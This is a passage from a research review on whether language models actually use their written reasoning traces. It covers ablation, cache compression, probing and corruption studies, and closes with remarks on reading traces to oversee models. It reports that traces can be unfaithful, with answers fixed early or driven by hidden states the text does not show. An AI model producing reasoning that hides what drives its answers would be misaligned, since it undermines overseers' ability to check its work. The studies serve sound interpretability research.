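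Dura and colleagues then set the selected heads to zero and tested the model on bare equations such as 14 + 312, word problems answered directly, and word problems answered with a chain of thought. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model solved.

| Heads set to zero | Equation | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected with activations from the same problem | 3 | 4 | 0 |
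| Selected with activations from another problem | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Selected with random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The selected heads are important when the model reasons step by step, but removing them also harms its performance on bare equations, where it has no chain of thought to read. They must therefore do something more general, such as handling numbers.

The fourth row is another reason for caution. Dura and colleagues selected these heads by how the model responded to random activations, and removing them still reduced the number of solved problems from 21 to 4. The selection method may partly find heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. They describe the selected heads as a group that supports several functions, including reasoning, and can't yet say which heads support which functions.

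### Rules, labels and derived facts

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, tried to strengthen a route rather than remove one. In their logic problems, every rule has a label, and the model keeps a running list of the facts it has derived. In one example, it has worked out that Gary is nice. Under Rule 13, nice things are round, so the model writes "Gary is round" and adds this to its list. Under Rule 14, round things are red, so it then concludes that Gary is red.

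The researchers looked at the attention patterns for this trace in the last layer of Qwen3-8B and described three types of heads. In an anchor head, each token attends mainly to itself. A copy head attends to the words of an earlier phrase in order, as when the model copies "Gary is round" into its list. In an aggregation head, many later tokens attend to a newly derived fact.

Copy and aggregation heads seem much closer to looking up earlier results than the routes in Llama-2 or the iteration head, which often lead back to the prompt. In one example, "Gary is round" is not in the problem, so the model must have derived it. But this only describes attention patterns in that example, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the next step depends on them.

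Their intervention concerns a different link, between a rule's label and its text. To select heads automatically, they counted an attention weight as strong if it exceeded 0.04. Let Hᵢⱼ be 1 if token i attends strongly to token j, and 0 otherwise. The score

Σ HᵢⱼHᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁ / Σ Hᵢⱼ

is then the share of strong weights that continue along a diagonal, where the next token attends to the next word. Both anchor and copy heads score highly. In the selected heads, typically 7% to 20% of the total, the researchers adjusted the attention scores to favour links from a rule's label to its own text, and blocked links to the text of other rules.

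The intervention strengthened these links only while the model processed the prompt. In the format shown, a label comes directly before its rule, and no token can attend to text that follows it. The strengthened links must therefore start from labels repeated later in the prompt, in the solutions to the worked examples. The intervention can affect the model's own trace only indirectly.

Adjusting the selected heads led to small improvements on most tests. Qwen3-32B went from 79.7% to 82.5% on a set of 600 logic problems, a gain of 17 problems, and from 88.0% to 89.7% on 300 ordering problems. OLMo-2 32B gained 2.5 and 3 points on the same sets, while the smaller Phi-4 gained nothing on the first and less than a point on the second. For both 32-billion-parameter models, accuracy also rose when the researchers adjusted aggregation heads instead, or all heads at once, so the benefit doesn't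 depend on the particular heads they selected.

The experiment suggests that a model can reason better if its labels are more closely tied to the rules they stand for. It did not change attention to the derived facts in the trace, so it does not show whether the model has to read "Gary is round" to conclude that Gary is red.

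## Whether the memory is the written text or the hidden states stored with it

Suppose a model reads "Gary is round" before it concludes that Gary is red. The words alone may be enough for the next step, or the model may also need information from earlier text that is stored in the hidden states at those words.

An experimenter can test this by keeping the words but recomputing their keys and values without the earlier text. In the arithmetic example, this means keeping "B = 5" but processing it without "B = 2 + 3". If the model still writes 6, the written 5 is enough. If it fails, the original cache probably held information that isn't in the words themselves.

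### The same summaries with a new cache

*MEMENTO* reports this comparison for a Qwen3-8B model trained to summarise its own reasoning. The model writes a block of reasoning, then a short summary with the formulas, values and decisions that later steps may need. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194. One summary, from a larger model's work on a problem about number sequences, gives the equations for the step size d and concludes that d must be 1, 2, 5 or 10. Once a summary is complete, software deletes the block's cache entries, so later tokens can attend only to the problem, the summaries and the current block.

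Hiding the blocks lowers accuracy somewhat, even when the summaries keep their original cache entries. On 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the summarising model got 57.3% right, while a copy trained on the same traces without summaries got 64.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised the summarising model to 64.9%, so the summaries and their cache entries can hold most of what the model needs.

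The decisive test concerns those entries. If x is the prompt, Tᵢ the current block and Mᵢ its summary, the model normally computes the entries for Mᵢ while it can attend to

x, M₁, …, Mᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ.

In the comparison, the model writes each summary in the same way, but software then discards the cache and processes the prompt and summaries again. The new entries for Mᵢ depend only on

x, M₁, …, Mᵢ₋₁

and on the summary itself. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

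The drop is too large to be chance. The lower figure comes from eight attempts at each problem, or 240 in total, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. But part of the drop may occur because the model was trained only with the original entries. Training a second copy with recomputed entries would show how much of the lost accuracy it could regain.

The text is also identical only at the moment the cache entries are changed. As the model continues from the changed entries, it may reason differently and write different summaries, so the 15-point difference measures the effect on whole solutions, not on the next step. The model still keeps about three quarters of its accuracy when it has only the text of the summaries from earlier blocks.

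### What the hidden states pick up

To see what information the entries can carry, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a real trace. They left the summaries unchanged, so none of them mentioned the passcode. They then trained classifiers to read the digits from the keys and values at the summaries. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data.

| Entries given to the classifier | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
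|---|---|---|
| Summary before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| Summary of the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Next summary | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The table gives the average accuracy per digit, for which chance is 10%. The next summary can't attend to the block with the passcode, but it can attend to the summary of that block, whose hidden states contain traces of the digits. Passing information on this way takes several layers. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier for the next summary did barely better than chance in the fourth layer (10.8%) but reached 26.5% in the last layer.

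The same thing happened in a transformer with four layers and 810,000 parameters. A classifier could still recover a little information about the digits seven blocks later. The amount hardly changed as the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%, so the researchers conclude that the leak comes from the architecture rather than from learning.

As in Merin's experiments, the hidden states carried information the model didn't need, so the classifiers can't show which information matters. The restart experiment shows that the model depends on something in the original entries, but not whether this is a number the summary left out, a plan or general information about what it has already tried. An experimenter could test this by exchanging only the part of the cache that encodes such a number.

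Other methods drop the words. In *HybridThinker*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to process nine special memory tokens after each reasoning step and keep the cache entries of those tokens as a compressed version of the step. The nine tokens are always the same, so everything specific to a step has to be in their hidden states, much as in a latent chain of thought. The method also keeps the step's original cache entries for the next three steps, then deletes them.

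With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.8% on four benchmarks, the same as a model that deleted nothing. LightThinker, an earlier method that deletes each step at once, averaged 62.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored two points below the uncompressed model but almost three points above LightThinker. The two methods also differ in training, so keeping recent steps explains only part of the gain.

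Hidden states without text can therefore stand in for older steps, while the next few steps benefit from the original entries, perhaps because exact numbers are easier to retrieve there. Liu, Zhao and colleagues observed that when recent steps always stayed visible during training, the model relied on them and learned to use the memory tokens less well. They attribute this to the recent steps being easier to read. But the entries at those steps hold hidden states as well as words, so the preference doesn't show that the model relies only on the text.

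### Moving one hidden state into a direct answer

If the hidden states of a trace contain the solution, copying one of them into a run without a trace might help the model answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They had the model solve a problem step by step and saved its hidden states. Then they told it to give only the final number, and replaced the state at the last position of this prompt with the state of one trace token from the same layer. Like the patches of Dura and colleagues, this inserts the information directly, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it through attention.

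For more than 99% of the problems, at least one such patch produced the right answer. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried patches at nearly every trace token in about half of the layers. In a sample of 100 problems, Llama 3.1 8B had about 65,000 successful patches, or 650 per problem. The average success of a single patch is more informative.

| State moved into the direct answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
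|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| From early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| From middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| From late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| At verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| At people and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| At the result of a calculation | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| At a number that enters a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| In the first quarter of the trace | 33.6% | 36.0% |
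| In the last quarter of the trace | 22.0% | 23.2% |

The patches seem to work mostly by making the model reason step by step, which it can do because the question is still in its context. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning steps despite the instruction, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a number, which is hardly more often than without a patch. The states that help most are those at verbs and early tokens. If the patches worked by delivering stored results, the states at calculated results and near the end of the trace should help most, but in Qwen the states at results do worse than no patch at all.

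This also changes how to read the results for traces that ended in a wrong answer. In all but six of Llama's 211 such traces, at least one patch led to the right answer, though on average only 12.6% of the patches did. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a failed trace often still contains the information needed for the solution. But the model may have made another attempt. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears, and the model has to count his fruit. The original trace multiplied 200 by 0.145 and got 29 pears. After a patch with the state at the word "find", the model took 45% of 200, added the resulting 90 pears to 200 and reached the correct total of 490, so that total was probably not already stored at "find".

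Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect. When they replaced successful patches in Llama with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer, so most of the effect depends on what the state contains. A state from another problem's trace would be a better control, because it could also prompt the model to start reasoning but couldn't contain the solution to the original problem.

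Some evidence suggests that states late in the trace store answers. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, too few for most full solutions, it solved the most problems with states from the last quarter. The researchers had to try at least 50 combinations of position and layer to find these states. But with a single combination from the first quarter, the model solved up to 80% of problems if it could write more.

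### Which parts of a trace a model can lose

Software that shrinks the KV cache performs a kind of large-scale ablation. It deletes the entries of tokens that seem unimportant, and the model has to continue with the rest. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu et al.) compared several rules for choosing these tokens. The table shows accuracy on 200 sampled GSM8K problems for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The model got 70% right with the complete cache.

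| Entries the rule keeps | Budget of 128 | Budget of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that recent tokens attend to most (SnapKV) | 72% | 72% |
| Recent ones and those with the most attention so far (H2O) | 37% | 61% |
| The first few and the most recent (StreamingLLM) | 6% | 56% |
| Those with small key vectors (KNorm) | 0% | 28% |

On these problems, a model can lose most of its trace if it keeps the entries it is currently attending to. SnapKV has more entries available than the budget suggests, because this version selects entries only every 128 tokens and the cache grows in between. The surviving entries may also carry information from the deleted ones, since the model computed them while it could still attend to those entries. Many traces also repeat important numbers, so the model can lose one copy without harm.

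The failures are no clearer as evidence about the trace, because a model that can no longer attend to what it was asked to calculate will fail whether or not it needs its earlier results. StreamingLLM keeps only a few tokens from the start, so in a long solution it deletes most of the question too. Liu and colleagues found that the two attention-based rules kept more of the question's keywords than the others did.

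Small caches sometimes made the models write more. On harder competition problems, the Llama model averaged 1,727 tokens with a full cache and 2,001 with one reduced by KNorm, close to the limit of 2,048. In one case it kept redefining the value of stickers and buttons and never reached an answer. This suggests it was recomputing or restating what it had lost.

### Correct answers without their derivation

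In these experiments, deleting entries also changes what the model writes next. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) avoided this by giving every compression method the same finished trace. Qwen3-8B first wrote a trace with its full cache. The researchers then compressed the trace's cache entries, but not the question's, and had the model write out its solution. A language model judged whether the reasoning in the solution was correct, and agreed with a human judge in 94.6% of 400 cases.

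| Cache for the trace | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.4% | 4.3% |
| All tokens, stored at 2 bits per number (KIVI) | 67.4% | 4.5% |
| 256 tokens that SnapKV selects | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| First few and most recent, 256 in total | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| No trace | 18.9% | 4.8% |

These are averages over three runs on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. With SnapKV, the model still gets half of the answers right, but in about two thirds of these cases it doesn't give a valid derivation. Its reasoning on these problems might have been poor even with the full cache, so Ai and colleagues separately examined the cases where the full cache had produced the same correct answer with valid reasoning. The reasoning became invalid in 64.8% of these cases with SnapKV and in 4.2% with KIVI.

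The likely reason is that a finished trace usually states the final answer, often more than once. The model needs only a few entries to repeat it, whereas a derivation draws on results throughout the trace. The model started from the answer and built an argument around it in 94% of the faulty solutions with SnapKV, compared with 58% of the much smaller number with the full cache. As the cache size increased, up to 8,192 entries, the answers recovered before the reasoning did.

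So the answer can survive without its supporting steps, but only after the model has found it. When Ai and colleagues compressed the cache while the model was still reasoning, SnapKV reduced the number of correct answers on the 2026 problems from 17 of 30 to 8, and none of those 8 had faulty reasoning. They see the same general pattern in this test, but the results, though small in number, suggest the opposite. Without a finished trace to copy from, the model loses the answer along with the steps.

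Losing the steps also makes an answer less stable. Ai and colleagues inserted a false answer at the start, in the middle or at the end of the trace. The model kept its original answer 92.8% of the time with the full cache and 61.6% of the time with SnapKV. When it changed its answer, it rarely adopted the false one and mostly gave some other answer.

KIVI shows that a model can work without full precision in its cached keys and values, as long as the cache keeps an entry for every token. This isn't evidence that the written text alone would be enough, because even at 2 bits per number, an entry can hold far more than the token's identity.

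### Continuing from written notes

Several methods discard both the old text and its cache, and have the model continue from a short passage. *MEMENTO* discusses four of them, including InftyThink and The Markovian Thinker. They divide the reasoning into chunks and train the model to start each new chunk from the question and a short passage carried over from the previous chunk. The model computes a new cache for this passage each time, as in *MEMENTO*'s restart test, but here it is trained under the same conditions it later works in, so it can learn to put everything it needs into the passage.

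PENCIL, a method from 2025, erases finished work inside a trace. As Sung and colleagues describe it, the model writes markers around each subproblem and its result. When it closes the subproblem, software deletes the working and keeps the result. If C is the earlier context, T the working and A the result, then

C T A becomes C A.

Sung and colleagues tested erasing a model's working on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. With eight items and a context of 512 tokens, a model with about 3 million parameters got 92.6% right when it erased its working, compared with 5.6% when it used an ordinary chain of thought. The ordinary traces outgrow the context, so this isn't a fair comparison of keeping and erasing, but it shows that short results can be enough to continue from. Sung and colleagues don't specify whether the software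 recomputes the cache entries for the results it keeps, so the model may be relying on more than the text of those results.

The external store they add allows a cleaner test because it holds only numbers, not the hidden states from the original calculation. When the model reads a number back, the number enters the context as new text, and the model computes new keys and values for it. With ten items, the model solved 91.8% of the problems. A model trained on the same traces but without access to the store had to predict each stored value itself, and solved 63.8%.

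A written value can therefore be enough without the hidden states stored with it. The knapsack problem suits this because a later step needs only the best value for a given set of items and weight limit. In competition maths, it's harder to know in advance what later steps will need, and a summary may leave out a failed approach or an assumption. The loss in *MEMENTO*'s restart test may partly come from such omissions, and training a model to write its notes for a restart could reduce that loss.

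### A trace as working state

To explain what a trace is for, *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who stands at a whiteboard and loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. What they write has to help them continue, but it doesn't have to explain to anyone else what they did. Levy and colleagues argue that the tokens of a trace are likewise the state of a computation, and that it is a mistake to read them as a description of it.

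Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that often comes up in counting problems. Each number depends on all the earlier ones,

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀, with C₀ = 1.

The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42, which it gets from 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. It needs the earlier numbers to find 42, but the trace is incomplete because it leaves out how the program combined them. The program could even calculate two numbers at a time and write only every second one (1, 5, 42).

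The symbols also don't have to mean what they seem to. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. The board would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52. The program would work just as well, but the numbers would mislead a reader.

Levy and colleagues argue conceptually, without experiments, that only tokens persist from one step to the next, because the model could recompute everything in the KV cache from them. This is true as long as all the tokens remain. In *MEMENTO*, the blocks are gone, and the summaries' cache entries hold information that the model can't recompute from the remaining text.

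The whiteboard comparison is imperfect because a transformer can use results it never wrote down, even in an ordinary trace, whereas a person who comes back to the board finds only the words. The counter states in unnumbered lists and the partial products stored in the hidden states at unrelated digits seem to be such results. They support the claim that traces are incomplete, and they also mean that decoding the tokens one by one would miss part of the state.

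There is less evidence that models give written values a private meaning. When Zhu and colleagues and Kang and colleagues edited a carry or sum, the models that followed the edit used ordinary arithmetic. A hidden code like the program's would have produced different results. But these are simple calculations with clear numbers, and phrases such as "let me check" may play a role that their wording doesn't reveal. Levy and colleagues themselves consider it possible that training on human text leads models to use words in roughly their usual sense.

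## When the answer does not depend on the written steps

A model that writes "B = 5" can still get the 6 directly from the prompt. Several studies from 2026 found that models often have an answer long before they finish reasoning. These findings can support three different claims, though they seem to suggest that the model didn't use the written steps to reach its answer.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
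|---|---|---|
| The answer was readable early | A probe finds it in the hidden states | Whether the model uses it, and whether it came from the prompt or from steps already written |
| The model didn't need the trace | Removing the whole trace leaves the answer unchanged | Whether the model used the trace anyway |
| The model didn't need the later part | Cutting the end leaves the answer unchanged, but removing everything doesn't | Which of the early steps mattered |

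### Cutting and corrupting traces

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought short after every sentence and asked for an answer at each point. On three sets of science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

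Researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning trace and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Because 6% wasn't among the answer options, it chose 4.67%, even though the correct answer, 7.2%, was listed.

A trace can influence answers without improving them. On one set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but cutting the trace changed answers more than on any other set except AQuA. Comparing accuracy with and without a trace therefore can't show whether the model uses it.

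How much the answer depended on the trace also varied with the model's ability. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of the larger model. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, answers depended less on the trace for larger models and for easier sums.

Corruption tests can miss a model's dependence on the trace if the trace ends with the answer. Suppose an experimenter changes both 5s in our example to 7s but leaves a last line that reads "The answer is 6". A model that answers 6 may have copied that line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to follow such a line rather than work out the answer again. When the trace had no such line, the earlier text mattered instead. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence for a direct path unless the experimenter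 also removes or changes the written conclusion.

### Answers that are readable before the trace

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) looked for the answer in the hidden states of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. They gave Gemma-3-4B 400 questions and examined the 258 it answered correctly. They used the logit lens and a Jacobian lens, which also accounts for how later layers typically transform a vector.

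An answer counted as readable if it ranked first in any layer at any token before the trace. This criterion is easy to meet, so it was also applied to a plausible wrong answer.

| Type of question | Right answer, logit lens | Right answer, Jacobian lens | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving one fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Combining two facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps of deduction or state tracking | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
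| Putting objects in order from clues | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

When the model was asked for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands, "Canberra" ranked first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written "Australia". By contrast, in the ordering puzzles the model seems to find the answer only as it writes.

Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit these early answers, so the results don't show that the model uses them. They did edit a readable value in questions about state capitals. The state was readable at two positions, but swapping it reliably changed the answer at only one of them. Merin had found the same with countries.

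Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, combined probes with removal of the trace. They tested five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. If μ_yes and μ_no are the average hidden states at the last token before the trace, for questions that the model goes on to answer with yes and with no, their probe is the direction

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

It scores a new question by how closely the question's hidden state points in this direction. The AUC is the chance that a random "yes" question gets a higher score than a random "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5. The results for Gemma 2 9B are typical.

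| Task | Correct without trace | Correct with trace | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was least readable on logical deduction, the task where writing out the steps helped most. The other four models also had their lowest AUC on this task, between 0.69 and 0.78.

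When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But with Gemma 2 9B on the sport task, 52% changed, even though the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly. The ellipsis may have caused some of these changes, since the same model got 77.8% right when told to answer directly.

Replacing the trace with a misleading one changed more than half of the answers in every model on the anachronism task, although writing out the steps contributed least to accuracy there. A model may therefore follow a trace it does not need, even when the trace contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give.

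Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of w to the hidden states at every token after the prompt. This flipped answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length did. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the matching wrong answer. They conclude that the early answer influences the final one. But they added the vector both while the model wrote the trace and while it answered. It may have changed the answer directly, or it may have produced the false statement about Messi, which then led to the wrong answer. Adding the vector only after a fixed trace would help distinguish these possibilities.

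### What probes find during the trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what the hidden states contain with what a reader of the text can tell. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and used three methods to predict the final answer from the first part of a trace:

- a probe that combines hidden states from all tokens so far
- an instruction that makes the model answer immediately
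- another language model that reads the text and reports whether it indicates an answer

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

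Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. A value near zero means that both improved at nearly the same rate, but their accuracy can still differ, and the probe was still somewhat ahead on the harder questions.

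In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the same answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. In one of them, the model went through the four possible meanings of "New World Order" three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. The forced answers on these questions support the claim that the model could have answered with little or no trace. They don't show how it reached its answer in the complete run, where it could also have copied a conclusion from the trace.

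The traces were still somewhat informative, however. Sentences in which the model reconsidered, corrected itself or had a sudden insight made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the others. In a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed around the time the model noticed a difference between two versions of the language. Such remarks therefore often seem to reflect real uncertainty, although the researchers didn't find that the remarks consistently came before or after the change in the prediction.

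A probe may also detect which option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this at the token just before a model names a wrong option. A probe on Qwen3.5-4B, run on artificial reasoning problems, identified the option about to appear with 96.6% accuracy. A second probe at the same positions identified the final answer with only 22.1% accuracy, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

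Han and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Their probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option, even before the trace had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe usually predicted the model's own answer rather than the correct one. This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding of early answers on similar questions. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe at once, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

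### When the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence after which the rest of the trace no longer affects the answer. They cut traces after each sentence, ended the reasoning there and made the model answer. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, that sentence contributes

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

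The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. If the confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92, the fourth sentence is the boundary.

The tests covered three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions. In gpt-oss-20b, one of the models, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came, on average, after 43% to 68% of this model's trace, depending on the task, but after only 13% to 23% of a Gemma 4 model's trace. Confidence stayed high after the boundary.

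These early answers still depended on the written steps. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces for which the model had answered wrongly without reasoning and the full trace raised its confidence by at least 0.5. An answer that appears a fifth of the way through such a trace can depend on everything written before it. In many traces, the model also had some confidence in a different answer before the boundary and later dropped it. On a set of competition maths problems, traces with such a change averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer.

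The researchers compared the two parts of a trace by changing some of the numbers in each by up to five. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b kept its answer on 2025 AIME problems.

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier part clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers deleted the rest of the trace when they changed numbers before the boundary, but they kept the earlier part intact when they changed later numbers, so the model could still find its answer there. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the model still reads some of the later part, even if it may not need it.

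A probe trained to recognise the boundary can stop the model early. On the competition maths problems, stopping at the probe's first signal shortened the trace by 39% on average and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row shortened it by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. The largest typical cut was 55%, but on the same problems the Gemma 4 probe signalled before the boundary in 16% of traces and never signalled in 25%.

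Some of the later sentences recheck the answer. If a check finds no mistake, the answer stays the same, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model would have corrected a mistake. We can call such a check unnecessary only in hindsight. Scalena and colleagues also caution that the later text may have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal.

Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task's difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found large differences between easy and hard questions. The results are compatible because Scalena and colleagues excluded the questions that a model could answer without a reasoning trace.

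### Removing and shuffling sentences

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and asked for the answer again. They call the share of removals that change the answer "necessity". For OpenAI's o4-mini, necessity was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was at most 15% on every task and 1.7% on medical questions.

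Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if removing a single step rarely changes the answer (low necessity) and the reasoning also does little for accuracy. A model can still need its trace when necessity is low. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of school maths problems when it answered directly and 96% when it reasoned step by step, yet removing any one sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding and conclude that the structure of the trace helps while the content of its steps doesn't. The result fits equally well with a trace that repeats its important numbers, since the model could still read a number elsewhere after one sentence containing it was removed.

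They reject redundancy as an explanation for the lowest scores. If a model has k independent routes to an answer, they argue, necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on judging whether film reviews were positive, which they take to imply at least 1,000 routes. But their own inequality,

necessity ≤ 1/k, or k ≤ 1/necessity,

gives an upper limit of 1,000, not a lower one. Two routes are enough to make every single removal harmless, as in an OR gate. Removing sentences in pairs or larger groups would be a better test.

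High necessity is ambiguous too, because removing a sentence may just push an unstable answer from one option to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a necessity of 76% when sorting news articles by topic, but got only 36% right.

In three small open models, Basu and Chakraborty also measured attention from the final answer to the trace in each layer. They compared the drop in this attention for the original trace with the drop for the same sentences in random order. The difference between the two drops ranged from 0 to 19 percentage points. They treat differences of about 7 points or more as a sign that the model processes the meaning of its steps, and smaller differences as a sign that it responds mainly to position.

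A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the largest difference on the attention measure, 19 points on film reviews, but only 3 on medical questions. Qwen3-0.6B had a difference of zero on school maths, yet removing a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer 55% of the time. This measure therefore doesn't tell us whether a model depends on its steps. Shuffling also changes the position of every sentence, which may account for part of even a large difference.

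### What makes the trace necessary

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that models usually reached the correct answer on easy questions despite errors in their traces, but followed the errors on hard ones. The trace's influence varied sevenfold between MMLU subjects, although the questions had the same format. In an analysis of 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the analysis could explain, and the type of error for 0.8%.

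How hard a question is depends on the model, and the weaker model's dependence on its trace rose more steeply as questions got harder. Training for reasoning partly offset this pattern in a DeepSeek model. Basu and Chakraborty found that conflicting evidence also matters. When a review contained both praise and criticism, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's verdict 35% of the time, compared with 3% when the review contained a single cue.

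*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers maximally serial tasks, whose steps can't be replaced by a fixed number of parallel passes. It proves that, however a model is trained, replacing its trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content lowers its accuracy on these tasks to the level a transformer could reach without reasoning. The theorem concerns problems of growing size, so a model might still solve a short one such as 1 + (2 + 3) without using the written steps.

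On short problems, the quality of the training data can decide which route a model learns. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer transformers on sequences such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

with arithmetic modulo 97. If an experimenter changes the 18 to 30, a model that uses the written step should answer 11. One that works from the prompt should still answer 96. Wang and colleagues call these stepwise and skip-step reasoning.

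When all the training sequences were correct, a model could predict every answer either by using the written step or by ignoring it and doing both operations itself. The models learned to use the written step, probably because that left only one operation to do. The researchers then replaced some of the numbers in the training data with random ones but kept the final answers correct. The models kept using the written step until its error rate passed a threshold, and then increasingly ignored it.

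When 1% of the prompts and 10% of the written steps contain errors, a model that follows the written step will be wrong about ten times as often as one that works from the prompt. The transformer first learned to follow the written step, which was easier, and later switched to working from the prompt, which was more accurate. In between, it spread its predictions almost evenly over all 97 numbers whenever the prompt and the written step disagreed. When 10% of both contained errors, it never moved past this stage.

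The models switched later when the prompt was harder to solve directly. When it required two operations before the written step's last one, the step had to contain more errors before the models stopped using it. Wang and colleagues suggest that long training on reasoning traces could make larger models depend less on those traces, but they tested only small models with one intermediate step. The pretrained models that Kudo and colleagues studied seemed to rely on their traces even for short arithmetic.

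### Reading traces to oversee models

Developers and researchers read traces to look for errors or harmful intentions. Evidence that a model uses a step shows that the step matters to the answer, but not that the text fully explains the answer. In the example about Lionel Messi, the false statement may have caused the wrong answer. Someone reading the trace would find that mistake but not the vector that Cox and colleagues had added to the hidden states. Levy and colleagues argue more generally that a trace can support a computation without describing it.

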